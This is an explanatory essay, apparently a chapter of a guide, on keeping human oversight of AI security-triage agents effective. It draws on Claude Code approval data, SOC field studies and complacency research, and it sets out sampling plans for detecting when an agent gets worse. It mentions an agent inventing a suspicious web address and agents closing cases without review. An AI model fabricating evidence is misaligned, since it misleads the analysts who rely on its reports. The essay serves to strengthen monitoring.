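The nearest large dataset is about software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

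Anthropic thinks new users who approve each step have little reason to interrupt the agent, because they can refuse a bad step, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. Users' reasons for interrupting partly support this, since 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. But 17 percent came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7 percent from users who already had enough help to continue alone.

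The same figures could also mean that users check less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted, and that the data don't show whether they were watching. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default they never liked.

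Experienced users may also differ from new users in more than experience. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it from the start, while those who didn't trust it may have stopped using it early.

Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence of a justified decline in oversight. Between August and December, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude itself judged which tasks were hardest and whether they had succeeded.

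### What 1,053 testers approved

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) described a test of how carefully people read the approval requests. It reported that users approve 97 percent of these requests, which alone doesn't prove carelessness because most commands are harmless. So the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

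Testers refused the dangerous command about 17 percent of the time early in a session and about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people. Attention may have declined over the session, or the testers who reached 50 requests before seeing the command may have been clicking quickly all along. The testers also had less to lose than usual, since they weren't working on their own projects.

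Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most approvals with "auto mode," an automated check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that this check let through. If they had reviewed only those commands, they would have caught about 5 percent, compared with 13.6 percent overall. This is further reason to build a SOC's test cases from threats that the agent missed.

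People rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code asked them to approve, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. This hints that people check more carefully when they get fewer, more substantial questions, although plans may also have more wrong with them or depend more on personal preference.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. Users will presumably approve far fewer actions individually, whether or not their trust has changed. A SOC that tracks its review rate should also record every change in settings. With Microsoft's agent, the review rate for benign verdicts may be near zero from the first day, because the agent closes those cases by default.

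### A closed case leaves little to interrupt

Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This is reasonable for programming, because a developer can watch the agent work, run the code, and inspect the changes before releasing them. Tests will also often fail if the code is wrong.

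A triage agent finishes within minutes, and analysts can't interrupt it once it has closed a case as benign. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, and that review habits may change more slowly or differently as trust grows in fields where checking an answer requires the same expertise as producing it. In triage, they could also change faster, because analysts who stop checking seldom see bad consequences.

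### What researchers saw inside two SOCs

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* reports on 14 months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large university. Two doctoral students worked there as first-line analysts and built an agent called the Companion, which investigates an alert and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. An analyst still had to close every ticket. For the last four months, experienced colleagues could choose to use the agent.

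Analysts used the Companion on 1.4 percent of tickets in the first four weeks and 47.9 percent in the last four. Near the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Use began to grow after the researchers added screenshots of the pages the agent had consulted. Before that, analysts had to repeat a search to be sure the model hadn't invented the result. With the screenshots, they could confirm a finding at a glance.

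The researchers argue that their observations ease the worry that analysts trust the agent too much. Across 108 tickets, analysts kept the agent's verdict 67 percent of the time. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered that the agent had invented it. But the published totals look less reassuring when broken down by verdict.

| Agent's draft verdict | Tickets | Verdicts that analysts changed |
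|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 30 | 8 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 28 |
| Benign | 38 | 0 |

Analysts changed many verdicts, but none of the 38 benign ones. The agent may have been right about all of them. If 2.7 percent of its benign verdicts were wrong, as in the illustrative batch of 1,000 reports, it would have had about a 35 percent chance of making no mistakes in 38. Or the analysts may have overlooked a mistake. The researchers didn't have anyone independently check the verdicts, and they say the agent's reasoning influenced the analysts.

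They also report that analysts grew more comfortable trusting the agent as they shaped its behavior. When analysts wrote their own instructions for the agent, a typical report kept 98 percent of its draft, measured by text similarity, compared with 70 percent under the original instructions. This may have little to do with trust, because the custom instructions set the layout as well as the investigation steps, and a draft in an analyst's preferred format needs less editing.

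In *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) describe a similar change from skepticism to regular use over six months in a multinational company's SOC. Their tools wrote database queries, traced the causes of incidents, and looked for computers that had stopped reporting to the security system. Analysts treated the output as provisional and considered whether they could inspect it quickly, whether similar inputs gave similar results, and whether it saved more work than it created. Even after adopting a tool, they often used its output only as a starting point.

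Both studies suggest that analysts can come to rely on an AI tool and still check its work, at least for some months. But neither reports whether the checks became quicker or less frequent, and none of the tools could close a case. The university's analysts used the Companion at their own risk, without official approval, and the researchers wonder whether trust would change if management approved it.

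### Why steady reliability is hard to monitor

Psychologists studied this problem in aviation long before language models. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, participants did a simulated flying task and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They had to notice when the system failed, and they caught far fewer failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They had little trouble catching failures when monitoring the engines was their only task.

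Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and doesn't go away with practice alone. If this carries over to triage, analysts are most prone to complacency when they check closed cases between live alerts. A SOC could set aside an hour for an analyst to do nothing but check closed cases.

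Complacency in this sense concerns attention rather than trust. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude toward the automation, and reliance as the behavior that follows. An analyst who distrusts the agent may still accept its verdicts because the queue is long. Distrust can also reduce attention, as when Elastic's analysts stopped reading the AI's inaccurate summaries because they didn't trust them.

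Lee and See also describe two ways in which trust can be too coarse, even if it is about right on average. One is poor resolution, when large differences in the automation's ability produce only small differences in trust. A team has this problem if an update doubles the agent's errors and the team still reviews the same number of cases. The other is poor specificity, when people trust a whole system because one part of it works. A team makes this mistake if it reviews fewer cloud alerts because the agent does well on phishing.

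People usually correct misplaced trust in automation by seeing how it performs when they rely on it. Closed cases rarely provide that feedback, so the SOC has to create it deliberately.

### Telling a justified decline from complacency

Suppose analysts review all 882 benign verdicts in a week. If 2.7 percent are wrong and analysts catch 54 percent of those errors, the catch rate in Microsoft's trial, they correct 13 missed threats. A few months later, they correct only six a week. The table gives two possible explanations.

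| | At the start | The agent has improved | Analysts check less carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed threats among the benign verdicts | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| Catch rate | 54% | 54% | 27% |
| Missed threats corrected | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| Missed threats that stay closed | 11 | 6 | 18 |

The override rate falls by the same amount in both cases, because the number of corrected threats is the number of errors multiplied by the catch rate. A manager who saw only the falling rate might cut reviews in both cases, even though three times as many threats stay closed in one of them.

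The table also leaves out mistaken overrides, which would outnumber correct ones by about nine to one at the trial's rates. The raw override rate could therefore fall mainly because analysts make fewer mistaken overrides, so a SOC should count only overrides that a second person has confirmed.

Test cases with known answers can distinguish the two explanations. If the team knows its catch rate used to be 54 percent, about 20 malicious test cases are enough to detect a fall to 27 percent four times out of five, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes a little over three hours. A steady catch rate on the tests, together with fewer confirmed errors in a random sample, is good evidence that the agent has improved.

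Time per review is a weaker indicator because it can drop for good reasons. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou timed themselves on eight real tickets during an earlier stage of the university project. They finished seven of them faster with the agent, and took about 40 percent less time on average, because the agent did much of the searching. A stronger sign is a review too short for the analyst to have opened the evidence.

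A SOC needs separate review rates for malicious and benign verdicts, because reviewing fewer malicious verdicts can increase the number of attacks it acts on. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a SOC that acts on every alert unless an analyst dismisses it, with analysts who judge correctly 90 percent of the time. The SOC acts on 97.1 percent of attacks when analysts review 12 percent of alerts, but only 88.5 percent when they review every alert, because they dismiss some real attacks. However, full review cuts the false-alarm rate from 12.6 to 0.7 percent. These figures are calculated from assumed values and don't apply to benign verdicts, where a review can only add detections.

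### How quickly a sample reveals a change

Once the agent closes cases alone, the size of the random sample that the SOC reviews determines how soon the team will notice that the agent is getting worse.

Suppose the agent closes 882 cases a week and its error rate doubles from 2.7 to 5.4 percent. With a 54 percent catch rate, the share of checked cases in which analysts find a threat rises from p₀ = 1.46 percent to p₁ = 2.92 percent. To detect this with 80 percent probability, while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the team needs to check roughly

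n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

cases, which comes to about 540. A 10 percent sample provides 88 cases a week, so it takes about six weeks. A 1 percent sample takes more than a year. The table shows how the time depends on the catch rate.

| Share of closed cases checked | Analyst hours a week | Weeks needed, 83% catch rate | Weeks needed, 54% catch rate | Weeks needed, 27% catch rate |
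|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 147 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 15 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 39 | 61 | 124 |

The 83 percent column uses the catch rate of analysts who worked without AI in Microsoft's trial. Hiding the agent's verdict from whoever checks the sample would therefore save about two weeks at a 10 percent sampling rate.

The formula is an approximation, and counting in whole cases makes the test slightly slower. In practice, analysts could check 88 cases a week for seven weeks and investigate if they find 15 or more threats. They would expect to find nine at the old error rate and 18 at the doubled one.

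At the doubled rate, the agent would miss about 24 extra threats a week, or more than 140 in the six weeks before the team could expect to notice. The regular sample is for catching changes the SOC doesn't know about. When the SOC knows that something has changed, such as the model behind the agent, it should check every closed case for a week. That takes as many hours as ten weeks of 10 percent samples, but it would probably reveal a doubling within days.

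A sample can also fail completely if the reviewers get worse at the same time as the agent. If the agent's error rate doubles and the reviewers' catch rate falls from 54 to 27 percent, they find as many threats as before. The SOC's chart stays flat while the number of missed threats doubles. The team therefore needs to keep using test cases for as long as it relies on the sample.

### Accepting or reopening a week's cases

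Factories use a related method called acceptance sampling. An inspector checks a random sample from a batch and rejects the whole batch if too many items are defective. No SOC seems to have published a plan of this kind for an AI agent's verdicts. Sophos comes closest with its sample checks, but it hasn't published how many errors in a sample would lead its analysts to reopen the rest.

For the agent in the example, each week's 882 closed cases could form one batch. Analysts would check 88 of them and reopen the other 794 if they found at least four threats.

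| Share of benign verdicts that are wrong | Chance of reopening the week's cases |
|---|---|
| 2.7% (the usual rate) | 4% |
| 5.4% (twice the usual rate) | 26% |
| 13.5% (five times the usual rate) | 88% |

The rule works well when the agent suddenly gets much worse, for instance because a new phishing campaign fools it. It works much less well when the agent gets only modestly worse. If the error rate doubled and stayed there, the rule would reopen at least one batch within six weeks 83 percent of the time. But it would also reopen at least one batch in 23 percent of six-week periods when nothing had changed, and each reopened batch takes about 132 hours to review.

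The SOC also has to decide what to do with the errors it finds. It could use them to correct the agent or to adjust the threshold for closing cases. Ndichu and colleagues say the field still lacks a formal, auditable way to do this without creating blind spots that attackers can control or causing "suppression drift," in which the system gradually filters out more than it should.
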